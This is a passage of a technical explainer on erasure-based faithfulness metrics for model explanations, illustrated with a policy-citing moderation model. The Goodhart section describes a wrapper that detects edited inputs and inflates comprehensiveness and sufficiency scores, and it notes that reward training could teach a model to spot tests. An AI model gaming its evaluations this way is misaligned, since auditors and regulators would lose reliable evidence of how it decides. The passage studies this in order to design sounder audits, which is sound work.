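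ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues had to generate 540 altered datasets to compare 18 methods. They also acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the explanations came from. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can evaluate only large sets of explanations together, so it cannot test an explanation of why a model removed one particular post.

Redundancy can also hide an important feature. If clauses A and B both cover harassment, a model retrained without A can learn to rely on B, and its accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove increasing shares of the input and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

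Retraining can also let a model infer the answer from what was removed. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 finding by Rong and colleagues that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal an image's class. The same problem could arise with policies. Suppose a tester deletes clause A from the prompt whenever the original model removed a post and cited A. A retrained model could learn that a missing clause A means "remove", and would then decide correctly without the clause. The test would wrongly suggest that the clause was unimportant. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a separate problem, which is that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry an explanation is.

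### A separate evaluator

EVAL-X avoids the leak by training its evaluator on random deletions. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Have We Learned to Explain?* after studying systems in which one network selects the important features and another predicts from them. One such system, L2X, appeared to recognise handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The selecting network had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the position of the pixel it selected.

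To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a third model on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden, whatever the image shows. This evaluator learns what the visible pixels reveal about the digit, but cannot learn a code based on which pixels are visible. When given the single pixel that L2X selected from each image, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. For a selection method that they designed to avoid such codes, accuracy fell much less, from 93.8% to 86.7%.

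One evaluator can serve many explanation methods, so this approach takes less compute than ROAR. But it measures what the evaluator can predict from the selected features, and Hase and colleagues object that this may differ from what the original model used. If a separate evaluator can predict "remove" from clause A and the post, the clause is adequate ground for removal, but the deployed model may still not have used it.

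Zheng and colleagues stay closer to the original model. They continue training a copy of it on examples with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input. During the test, they erase a random part of the rationale, never exceeding that share of the input. If the limit is 10% of a 300-word text and the rationale has 60 words, each run erases at most 30 of them. This keeps the test inputs similar to those the copy has learned to handle. To check the method, they made explanations worse by known amounts, and it recovered the correct order better than earlier measures did. The result still describes the copy, however, and Basu and Chakraborty argue that an auditor needs to know whether the model is faithful as deployed, rather than whether it would be if it understood altered inputs.

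### Training the tested model on erased text

Another solution is to train the model on erased inputs before deployment. In Hase and colleagues' version, each training batch contains every example twice, once in full and once with all but 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens erased at random. Both copies have the same label. Because the model that makes the decisions has itself learned to handle erased text, a tester can examine its individual decisions.

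This training lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but improved accuracy on erased text by up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement function made almost no difference after the training.

Training on erased inputs also changed the erasure scores a lot. Hase and colleagues used random search to find the rationale with the best score, and compared ordinary models with models trained on erased copies. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best comprehensiveness averaged 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for the others. On sentence pairs, training on erased copies worsened the best sufficiency from −0.02 to 0.15. They explain that when a model has never learned from erased text, it is easier to find words whose removal pushes its confidence to an extreme. So some of the ordinary models' good scores came from unfamiliar inputs. Hase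 and colleagues warn against choosing ordinary models on the grounds that they seem easier to explain, and acknowledge that their training may not remove all the influence of the seed and the prior.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this approach so that a model can handle any amount of erasure. During training, they leave half of each batch intact. For each example in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They then test statistically whether the model's internal responses to masked test inputs resemble its responses to randomly masked validation data. This test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that an input is familiar.

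One way to measure faithfulness is to mask the most important tokens, for example the top 10%, recalculate the importance of the rest, and repeat until every token is masked. The faster accuracy falls compared with random masking, the more faithful the explanation. Recalculating matters because a word can become important once another word with the same meaning is masked.

Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa models trained this way lost no accuracy on ordinary text, though they needed up to about twice as much training and sometimes failed to learn two artificial reasoning tasks. Normally trained models did worse on fully masked text than a rule that always gives the most common answer, which is direct evidence that masked text was out of distribution for them. Madsen and colleagues say the method does not immediately transfer to models that generate text, because it relies on the mask tokens RoBERTa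 was pretrained with.

Training on erased policies would also require labeling the posts again for each version of the policy. A review with missing words can keep its original label, because the label describes the complete review. But deleting a clause from a policy may change the correct decision. If the developer deleted the harassment clause and kept "remove" as the correct answer, the model would learn to enforce rules that are not in its prompt.

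Hase and colleagues also never erase the question when an example contains a question and a document, because the question defines the task. In a moderation prompt, the tester should leave the task instructions, the list of allowed answers and the post intact.

### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras change the erasure instead of the model. Their soft erasure sets some of the numbers that represent each token to zero, depending on the token's importance score. If "insult" has an importance of 0.8, the comprehensiveness test zeroes each of the token's numbers with a probability of 0.8, and the sufficiency test keeps each one with a probability of 0.8. Both tests apply soft erasure to every token in the input, so the tester does not have to decide how many tokens belong to the rationale.

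They evaluated the change by diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores a more faithful explanation above a less faithful one, in this case a random one. Soft erasure raised it from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, averaged over four datasets. But soft comprehensiveness did worse than the original on reading comprehension (0.406 compared with 0.434), and soft sufficiency did worse on news topics (0.294 compared with 0.385).

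These figures are modest, since guessing which explanation is the random one would be right about half the time. Ties count against a metric and may account for part of the shortfall. Soft erasure improves on the original scores, but a single result is still unreliable.

Soft erasure also offers little for a cited clause. A citation such as "Clause A" has no graded importance scores, so the tester would have to give every token in the clause an importance of 1 and every other token 0. Soft erasure would then zero the whole clause and leave the rest intact, which is the same as zero-vector replacement, one of the less successful options in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

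### Repairs available to an outsider

Most of these repairs require access that an outside auditor rarely has.

| Repair | Tests the deployed model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining after removal | No | Training data and the means to train many models |
| Separate evaluator | No | Training data and the means to train one more model |
| Training on erased text | Yes, if the developer did it before release | Control over the model's training |
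| Soft erasure | Yes | The numbers that represent each token |
| Better edits and comparisons | Yes | Permission to submit prompts |

An outsider can use soft erasure on a model with downloadable weights, but for a company's hosted model only the method in the last row is available. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed a test for hosted models. They ask a chatbot to classify a text and to list the words it needs to do so. A program replaces those words with "[REDACTED]" and gives the result to the chatbot in a new session. The classification prompt includes a note that words may be redacted, and "unknown" is an accepted answer. If the listed words were necessary, the chatbot should no longer be able to classify the text.

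This is fairer than plain deletion because the marker keeps the sentence grammatical and the notice explains what the marker means. The test also uses the same prompt before and after the redaction, so the notice cannot account for a difference between the two answers. Madsen and colleagues also checked that the notice barely affected the accuracy of Llama 2, the largest model they tested. The test needs no probabilities, but it gives a yes-or-no result for each text instead of a score. It also assumes that the model understands redaction, which Madsen and colleagues say is impossible to prove. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same marker to keep sentences grammatical.

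Other recent papers on large language models erase text in different ways. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) replaces tokens to keep the input's length stable, and recommends comparing only results that used the same replacement. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces a model's entire written reasoning with a single "...", following a finding by Zaman and Srivastava that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to write more realistic alterations.

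Plain deletion is still used, including in content moderation. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a system that flags unsafe prompts and marks the passages that explain its decision. Deleting the marked passages lowered the probability of "unsafe", and deleting more of them lowered it further. A faithful explanation would produce this pattern, but so might the growing gaps in the prompt. Deleting random passages of the same length would help distinguish the two causes.

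Basu and Chakraborty show that such a comparison can change the result. They erased individual steps in the written reasoning of ten large models, all available through their developers' interfaces. To pass the original test, a model needed a raw score of at least 0.5. To pass theirs, the chosen steps had to beat random ones more than 55% of the time. The tests disagreed in 44% of 120 cases, and in 92% of those disagreements only the raw score was a pass. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered commonsense questions, removing almost any step disrupted the answer, so raw comprehensiveness was 0.95 even though the chosen steps beat random ones only 19% of the time.

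The method uses 50 random selections for each explanation, so it takes about 50 times as much computing. Testing a cited clause takes less, because a policy with twelve clauses has only eleven others to delete.

### Deleting a clause without damaging the policy

Suppose clause A bans harassment and clause C begins "Clause A does not apply to satire". If the tester only deletes A, the policy starts at B and refers to a rule that no longer exists. The tester can instead reletter the clauses and remove the reference, or replace A with an unrelated rule of similar length. The invented results below show why trying more than one edit is useful.

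| Policy the model receives | Confidence in "remove" | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause A deleted, with the gap and the reference left in | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Clause A deleted, clauses relettered and the reference removed | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Clause A replaced with a rule on image sizes and the reference removed | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Uncited clause D deleted, with a similar gap and broken reference | 0.62 | 0.28 |

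Plain deletion gives clause A a comprehensiveness of 0.35, but most of that probably came from the damaged text, so it supports the citation less strongly than it appears to. Deleting an uncited clause in the same way has nearly as large an effect, and the two tidier edits each produce a fall of about 0.10.

The repairs can themselves affect the model's decision. Removing the reference in clause C also removes the exception for satire, which might raise the model's confidence in "remove" and hide part of clause A's influence. The tester can check this by removing only the exception and leaving A in place. Relettering needs a similar check, since Herrewijnen and colleagues report that removing a single comma can change a language model's answer. They also note that a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so each version of the policy needs several runs.

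Markers also have meanings. "Clause A: [REDACTED]" suggests that a rule exists but is hidden, and a model might infer it from the surrounding clauses. "Clause A: repealed" suggests that the policy's authors dropped a rule, which a model might read as permission. Replacing the clause with a rule that has no bearing on the post avoids both implications.

The sufficiency test can leave a policy with no rules, for example if the only clause kept is a list of protected groups. Carton and colleagues' normalised scores require a run with an empty policy, which has the same problem. For their baseline, Basu and Chakraborty keep the instructions and leave the content blank. A tester could likewise keep the heading "Policy" with nothing under it. Writing "there are no rules" would be a different test, because that statement means everything is allowed.

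A model given a blank policy may ask for the missing text or refuse to decide. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that unnatural inputs can trigger refusals. The tester should record these responses separately, because counting them as "keep" would make the missing clauses look more influential than they were.

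## The objection that scores can rise while explanations stay the same

Even careful edits are a reliable test only if nobody has prepared the model for them. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised models' comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving the explanations, and concluded that the two scores are unfit to be benchmarks.

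*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Hsia and colleagues accept that no benchmark measures everything that matters, but they expect efforts to raise a benchmark score to bring real progress. Reducing errors on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, required advances in computer vision. Hsia and colleagues' own method raises the erasure scores without any comparable advance.

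### The limit on the combined score

Let *c* be the model's confidence in its decision on the full input. Its confidence after the rationale is deleted cannot be lower than 0, so comprehensiveness cannot exceed *c*. Its confidence on the rationale alone cannot be higher than 1, so the gain in confidence from keeping only the rationale cannot exceed 1 − *c*. This gain is the sufficiency score with its sign reversed. Adding it to comprehensiveness gives a combined score:

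combined score = [*c* − *m*(rationale deleted)] + [*m*(rationale alone) − *c*]

= *m*(rationale alone) − *m*(rationale deleted) ≤ 1

If *c* is 0.90, for example, comprehensiveness can reach 0.90 and the gain can reach 0.10. A less confident model has a lower maximum comprehensiveness and a higher maximum gain, but the limit on the total stays at 1.

Since *c* cancels out, the combined score depends only on how the model responds to erased inputs. Ordinary users never submit these, so a developer can change the responses to them without changing any decision that users see.

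### A wrapper that detects erased inputs

Hsia and colleagues did this by adding a wrapper, a program that receives each input before the original model does. The wrapper contains a detector, a BERT model that classifies the input as a full text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale deleted. If text has been removed, the detector also estimates which label the model gave the full text. They trained a separate detector for each combination of model and explanation method, using all three versions of every training example.

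The wrapper passes full texts to the original model. It sets the confidence in the original label to 1 if it detects a rationale alone, and to 0 if it detects a text with its rationale removed.

In the paper's illustration, a model is 0.7 confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. The rationale is "like acting is great", and deleting it leaves "I this movie. The". The original model's confidence is 0.8 for the rationale alone and 0.4 for the remainder, so the combined score is 0.4. The wrapper changes these to 1.0 and 0.0, which raises the combined score to its maximum of 1. The confidence for the full review is still 0.7, and the rationale is the same.

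The table shows the results for film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. The integrated gradients method estimates each token's importance from the model's gradients.

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness: original | Comprehensiveness: with wrapper | Sufficiency: original | Sufficiency: with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
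| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

With the wrapper, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.65, higher than any method without it. The paper gives identical figures for random words on BoolQ, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. But the pattern holds on other datasets. On clinical trial reports, random words with the wrapper scored 0.65, while the best method without it scored 0.16. On reading comprehension, the scores were 0.75 and 0.31.

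Sufficiency changed less than comprehensiveness because it had less room to improve. On the film reviews, the original model's confidence averaged 85.8% on the rationale alone, close to the maximum, and 77.7% on the remaining text, far above the minimum. The detector's mistakes also kept some scores below the limit. On BoolQ with LIME, where the detector was 99.8% accurate, the combined score rose from 0.16 to 1.00.

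Hsia and colleagues report that the detectors correctly identified 99% of full texts on average, so predictions and explanations rarely changed. Deleting the rationale lowers the wrapped model's confidence because the detector responds to the missing words. The drop is therefore no evidence of how the model classifies a complete review.

A similar wrapper would be easy to build for a moderation model. It could detect any edit by comparing the policy it receives with the deployed text. It could then run the original model on the full policy, record which clause the model cites, and lower the confidence whenever that clause is missing. In the earlier example, clause A had a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.05. With this wrapper they would be 0.90 and −0.10, the best possible scores for a starting confidence of 0.90. Deleting an uncited clause as a control would not expose the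 wrapper, because the wrapper could return the original confidence whenever the cited clause is still present.

### Explanations that encode the label

Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a separate evaluator that Jethani and colleagues trained on randomly masked inputs to detect explanations that merely encode the label. Such an explanation might select a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

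Their first method encodes the label in more informative words. They count how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. After the model classifies a new review, they highlight the words in it that are most typical of the predicted label. The explanation uses no other information about the model, so if the model classified a review as negative because of a sarcastic last line, the method might still highlight "dreadful" in the first line.

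EVAL-X can predict the label from such words because they are typical of it. Hsia and colleagues count an explanation as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy is more than 10% below the original model's 92.5%. With one highlighted word, EVAL-X reached only 61.5%, so it did detect these explanations. With ten words it reached 83.7%, just enough for the explanations to go undetected, and with 100 words it nearly matched the original model.

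Their second method avoids even that by querying the evaluator with words from the review until one produces the desired label. They use that word as the explanation, so the evaluator's accuracy matches the original model's exactly. When they had no access to the evaluator, they trained four approximations of it and chose words by majority vote. This escaped detection on both of their accuracy measures at 50 words or more.

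A moderation model could also encode its decision in a citation. If it cited the harassment clause for every removal, the citation would perfectly predict "remove", no matter what had led to each decision.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, partly defend EVAL-X. They define an explanation as encoding the label if the choice of what to highlight gives information about the label beyond the highlighted content. They prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the label. The proof assumes that the evaluator's probabilities are exact, but Hsia and colleagues' second method can exploit a trained evaluator's errors.

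The guarantee also fails when explanations have a length limit. Puli and colleagues built images in which a colour determines which of two animal pictures decides the label. One explanation showed only the deciding picture and hid the colour. It scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, where closer to zero is better. Another explanation always showed the same picture, and so encoded nothing. It scored −0.61. Puli and colleagues propose a new score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding. STRIPE-X reversed the order, giving the first explanation −0.87 and the second −0.61.

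They found the same problem in explanations from Llama 3. Each test review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another, and ended either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Llama 3 had to judge the review's opinion of the film and select every word it had based that judgment on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the ending, which determined which adjective applied. Similarly, a moderation model allowed to cite only one clause might cite the ban on harassment and omit the clause that determines whether the ban applies.

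Written explanations can also reveal the label, for example by restating the answer. *RORA* (2024) detects such leaks by training a small model to predict the label from the explanation alone and identifying the words that model uses.

### How far the objection reaches

Hsia and colleagues show that a high score doesn't prove an explanation is faithful once someone has tried to raise the score. They don't show that the scores are misleading when a model has never been optimised for them. Their wrapper needed a purpose-built detector, and their experiments give no reason to think that ordinary training produces one. If a model's developer never used the scores, errors are more likely to come from damaged policies and unfamiliar inputs.

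It also matters whether someone optimises the model or only the explanation. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, left the model unchanged and searched for the ranking of words with the best combined score. On short film reviews, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, the best of the standard methods.

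Zhou and Shah then tested whether Goodhart's law had made these explanations worse in other ways:

- **Other measures.** They used four other measures of how deleting or restoring words affects the model. The search was best on one: it had to remove 25.2% of the words to change a decision, compared with 28.1% for LIME. It was competitive on two others. On the fourth, random explanations did best, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in the measure.
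- **Small changes to the ranking.** If the search had exploited quirks of the model, slightly reordering the words should have ruined its scores. They fell a little faster than those of other methods but mostly remained the best.
- **Known reasons.** They trained models on reviews with random labels and inserted words that revealed the label, so they knew which words a successful model had to use. The search found all of the short insertions, as LIME did. It was less successful when the clues were small changes such as "a" to "the", as were the other methods.

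This is good evidence that searching for a high-scoring explanation does not have to make the explanation worse, although most of the evidence comes from one model and one dataset. It does not answer Hsia and colleagues' objection, because their wrapper changes how the model responds to erased inputs, while Zhou and Shah's search leaves those responses unchanged.

A whole research field can also optimise for a score by favouring the methods that do well on it. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) compared people's ratings of ten question-answering systems with the systems' automatic scores. The scores correlated poorly with the ratings and became less informative the more researchers used them. This is only indirect evidence about erasure scores, because the study's main scores measured agreement with human-selected answers and evidence, and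 people rated how good the explanations seemed.

### Whether training on erased inputs is an answer

Training a model on erased inputs makes both scores harder to inflate by accident, and Hase and colleagues argue that developers should then be "comfortable optimizing" for them. Madsen and colleagues likewise trained on masked text, then searched for the explanation with the best faithfulness score.

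A very high score can still need careful interpretation. Madsen and colleagues scaled one score so that 100% would mean an explanation immediately reduced the model's accuracy to its level on fully masked text. On short film reviews, the search reached 187%. They explain that masking only the words that support a label can lead the model to predict the opposite one, so its accuracy falls below its level on fully masked text. The score therefore partly depends on the words left unmasked.

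Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that such remedies address a glaring flaw, but say nobody has given a positive argument that the repaired scores are useful. They think unfamiliar inputs reveal a deeper problem, which may remain even when the model is familiar with those inputs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* supports their doubts in the case of retraining after removal by proving that explanations containing less information about the model can score better.

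Training on erased text also wouldn't stop a developer from adding a wrapper afterwards. A detector can spot a mask token or a missing clause just as easily when the underlying model has seen many of them. Hsia and colleagues did not test their wrapper on a model trained this way, so it is unknown how well it would work on one.

### Use as a training reward or compliance threshold

Rewarding a model for a high combined score would encourage it to depend on the clauses it cites, but it would equally encourage the wrapper's behaviour, because the model's confidence on the full policy cancels out of the score. The model could learn to recognise edited policies and respond with extreme confidence, even if nobody designed it to.

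Using only one of the scores would create a different incentive. Rewarding comprehensiveness alone favours high confidence on the full input, because the score cannot exceed that confidence, *c*. Rewarding sufficiency alone favours low confidence on the full input, because a model that starts barely above 0.5 on a two-way decision can become almost 0.5 more confident when only the rationale remains. Either reward could make the model's stated confidence less reliable without changing how it decides.

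El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The wrapper fits the weak form because the explanations stay the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. Nobody has measured this distribution for cited clauses, so a developer who uses the scores in training should judge the result by a test that was not part of the reward.

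A compliance threshold gives companies a similar incentive. If a regulator required a comprehensiveness of at least 0.50, a company whose model scored 0.10 would find it cheaper to add a wrapper than to change how the model decides. It might not even need a wrapper. A blog post, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), points out that explanation methods often disagree about the same decision, so a lender can choose an explanation that is faithful by some definition but still hides the real reason for refusing a loan. Hsia and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which a company uses a fake explanation method to hide a model's biases and still gets high scores.

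Zhou and Shah point out that the erasure scores are easy to optimise because they use only the input, the explanation and the model's output, all of which are available to whoever produces the explanation. Accuracy tests, by contrast, compare a model's answers with correct labels that the model cannot see. A regulator could keep part of the erasure test hidden by choosing the edits itself and not announcing them.

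Keeping the edits secret would not be enough if the wrapper reacts to any change in the deployed policy. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when erased inputs look like ordinary ones. An auditor could therefore write several complete policies in new wording, some with a ban on harassment and some without, and submit the same post with each. A detector would then have no original text to compare them with and no gap to find. The company would also have to let the auditor change the policy and confirm that the model being tested is the one it deploys.

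## The view that different metrics answer different questions

An auditor who has ruled out wrappers and damaged policies can still get conflicting results, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different clauses. Suppose a moderation policy has four clauses:

- Clause A bans harassment.
- Clause B says that the exemption in clause C does not cover posts about private individuals.
- Clause C exempts satire from every ban in the policy.
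- Clause D bans personal insults.

A user posts a satirical sketch about a neighbour, and the model removes it with a confidence of 0.90. Clauses A and D both ban the post. Clause C, which exempts satire, would protect it if clause B did not limit that exemption. The figures below are invented, and those for clause A are the same as in the first example.

| Cited clause | Confidence with the clause deleted | Confidence with the clause alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
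|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the ban) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B (the limit on the exemption) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Clause A is the better explanation by sufficiency (lower is better), and clause B is better by comprehensiveness (higher is better). Both calculations are correct. If A is the only clause, the policy bans harassment with no exemptions, which is enough reason to remove the post. B alone bans nothing, since it only limits an exemption that is no longer in the policy. Deleting A leaves D in force, so the model still removes the post, but deleting B restores the exemption for satire, so the model leaves the post up.

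The two scores can disagree even if all five confidence figures are exactly right, so more runs or cleaner edits would not reconcile them. The tester still has to decide which clause better explains the removal.

### Rank non-equivalence

Shanklin and colleagues call this kind of conflict rank non-equivalence. Two metrics are rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and one input, they rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. A single reversal is enough, so the term doesn't indicate how often the metrics disagree.

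They prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third metric, explanation infidelity, are rank-non-equivalent in every pairing. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each feature a number. It is the average squared error from using these numbers to predict how far the model's score will fall when the input changes, so lower is better.

The proof uses a model with four features whose score is 20 when all four are present. (Dividing by 20 turns the score into a probability.) Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Shanklin and colleagues compare three explanations and calculate both erasure scores for the two features that each explanation ranks highest.

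| Numbers given to features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best of the three on one metric. The top row's explanation predicts all four single removals exactly, yet its top two features are worth only 1 point on their own. Features 3 and 4 hardly matter individually, but removing both causes a 19-point drop.

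In the proof's model, the metrics disagree even though adding a feature never lowers the score. Features that lower the score, such as the satire exemption that counts against removal in the moderation example, therefore cannot be the general explanation for the disagreement.

### The three choices in every metric

Shanklin and colleagues trace these disagreements to three choices. Whoever designs a metric has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine the judgements into a single number:

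faithfulness = combine over all comparisons [ judge( *m*(full input), *m*(altered input) ) ]

They rewrote eight published metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations the same way as the original. Six of the metrics show the range of choices.

| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A fall in confidence | Only one comparison |
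| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | High confidence | Only one comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | The input without its top-ranked parts, in growing amounts | A fall in confidence | Average |
| Prediction gap on important features | The input with random changes to its top-ranked features | Any change in confidence, up or down | Average |
| Explanation infidelity | The input with random changes | A change close to the predicted one | Average |
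| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random groups of features replaced | Larger falls for groups with more total importance | Correlation |

How a metric scores a change in the model's confidence matters when a clause is an exception. Suppose deleting clause C raises the model's confidence in "remove" from 0.90 to 0.96. The clause's comprehensiveness is −0.06, which counts against citing it. Under a metric that rewards any change, such as the prediction gap, it would score 0.06, which counts in its favour. Clause C did influence the model, but as a reason to keep the post. Whether it belongs in the explanation depends on whether a citation should name everything that affected the decision or only the reasons for it.

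The framework covers only importance scores and selected parts of an input, so it applies to a cited clause but not to a paragraph of free text.

### Why "faithful" leaves the choices open

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers who disagree about faithfulness share a general idea, that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but that this idea is too general to determine a test. They place the disagreement somewhere between having rival ideas of what the word means, as people do with fairness, and agreeing on exactly what to measure but differing in how accurately they measure it.

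Their main argument is that accuracy requires a definite claim, and a rationale doesn't contain one. Citing clause A could mean that the decision depended on the clause or that the clause supports the decision. Importance scores are equally ambiguous, since a reader could take them as predictions of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out the few most important features. Only the explanation's purpose can determine which claim it makes. Shanklin and colleagues find a precedent in a 2021 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, who called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed that explanations should be faithful to the causal story people read into them.

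The rewritten formulas support the case against measurement error because they reproduce each metric exactly. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency therefore define two different quantities, rather than imperfectly measuring the same one.

Shanklin and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that researchers share one idea of faithfulness. Their framework admits only metrics that compare a model's outputs, so all eight naturally share a standard based on outputs. They also mention a rival idea, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. The unlearning experiments by Tutek and colleagues come closer to testing this idea, which comprehensiveness cannot test with any choice of edited inputs. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of metric they studied.

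They also leave open whether the replacement function is part of what a metric measures or a source of error in measuring it. With a policy, it can be either. A gap in the lettering is a source of error. But replacing clause A with a rule that permits harassment tests what the model would do if the policy allowed harassment, whereas deleting the clause tests what it would do if the policy did not mention harassment. When two edits give different results, as they sometimes did for Basu and Chakraborty, the tester should check whether the edits represent the same alternative policy before dismissing the difference as noise.

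### What credit law settles

Shanklin and colleagues use American credit denials to show how a setting can justify some of these choices. No rule prescribes how lenders select the principal reasons they state, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The denial notices are meant to discourage discrimination by forcing lenders to give reasons, and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors in their records.

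The federal consumer finance regulator said in 2022 that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still require accurate reasons.

The case study examines a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It has four steps:

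1. Group related features into factors that a lender could name in a notice, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Switch the factors one by one from the reference values to the applicant's values, in every possible order, and average how much each factor changes the score.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages as the principal reasons.

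The averages in step 3 are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, so the reference profile should reflect the standard for approval. The official interpretation gives a similar example, in which the lender compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. This comparison also tells applicants where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues think a profile closer to the passing mark would be easier to justify.

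The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that work together. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whether or not other factors are present.

| Factor | Average contribution | Fall in the risk score if only this factor improves |
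|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Whichever of the two linked factors switches last gets all 4 points, so each averages 2. A notice limited to two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries, although improving either linked factor would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

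Ranking factors by the effect of improving each one alone can miss factors that matter. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Improving one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would get any credit for the penalty. Clauses A and D overlap in this way, and Shapley values would divide the credit between them.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that there are reasons on both sides in this setting, and they propose no replacement rule. They leave the choices about judging and combining results to future work. So even with a statute, official guidance and two stated purposes, they could justify only part of one of the three choices. Their approach makes the remaining choices visible, but an auditor who needs a verdict may still have to make some of them with little guidance.

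### Ranking metrics by accuracy

Other researchers treat disagreement between metrics as a reason to find out which ones work best. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) opens with a one-line film review and four explanations of a model's decision about it. LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency but first on a metric based on how many words a tester must delete to change the decision.

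To choose between metrics, they introduced diagnosticity, which Zhao and Aletras later used to evaluate soft erasure. For two explanations *u* and *v*:

diagnosticity = P( the metric ranks *u* above *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v* )

Measuring diagnosticity requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful, but faithfulness can't be observed directly. Chan and colleagues therefore paired explanations from standard attribution methods with random importance scores. They assumed that the attribution method's explanation was very likely to be more faithful, because it uses information about the model and the random scores don't. They proved that if this assumption fails with probability at most ε, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. They presumed that ε is small but did not measure it.

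The experiments tested six metrics on two kinds of model, BERT and a simpler convolutional network, with 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. The table gives averages over two sets of film reviews and one set of news articles.

| Metric | Diagnosticity: BERT | Diagnosticity: convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
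| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (does confidence rise as more important words return?) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
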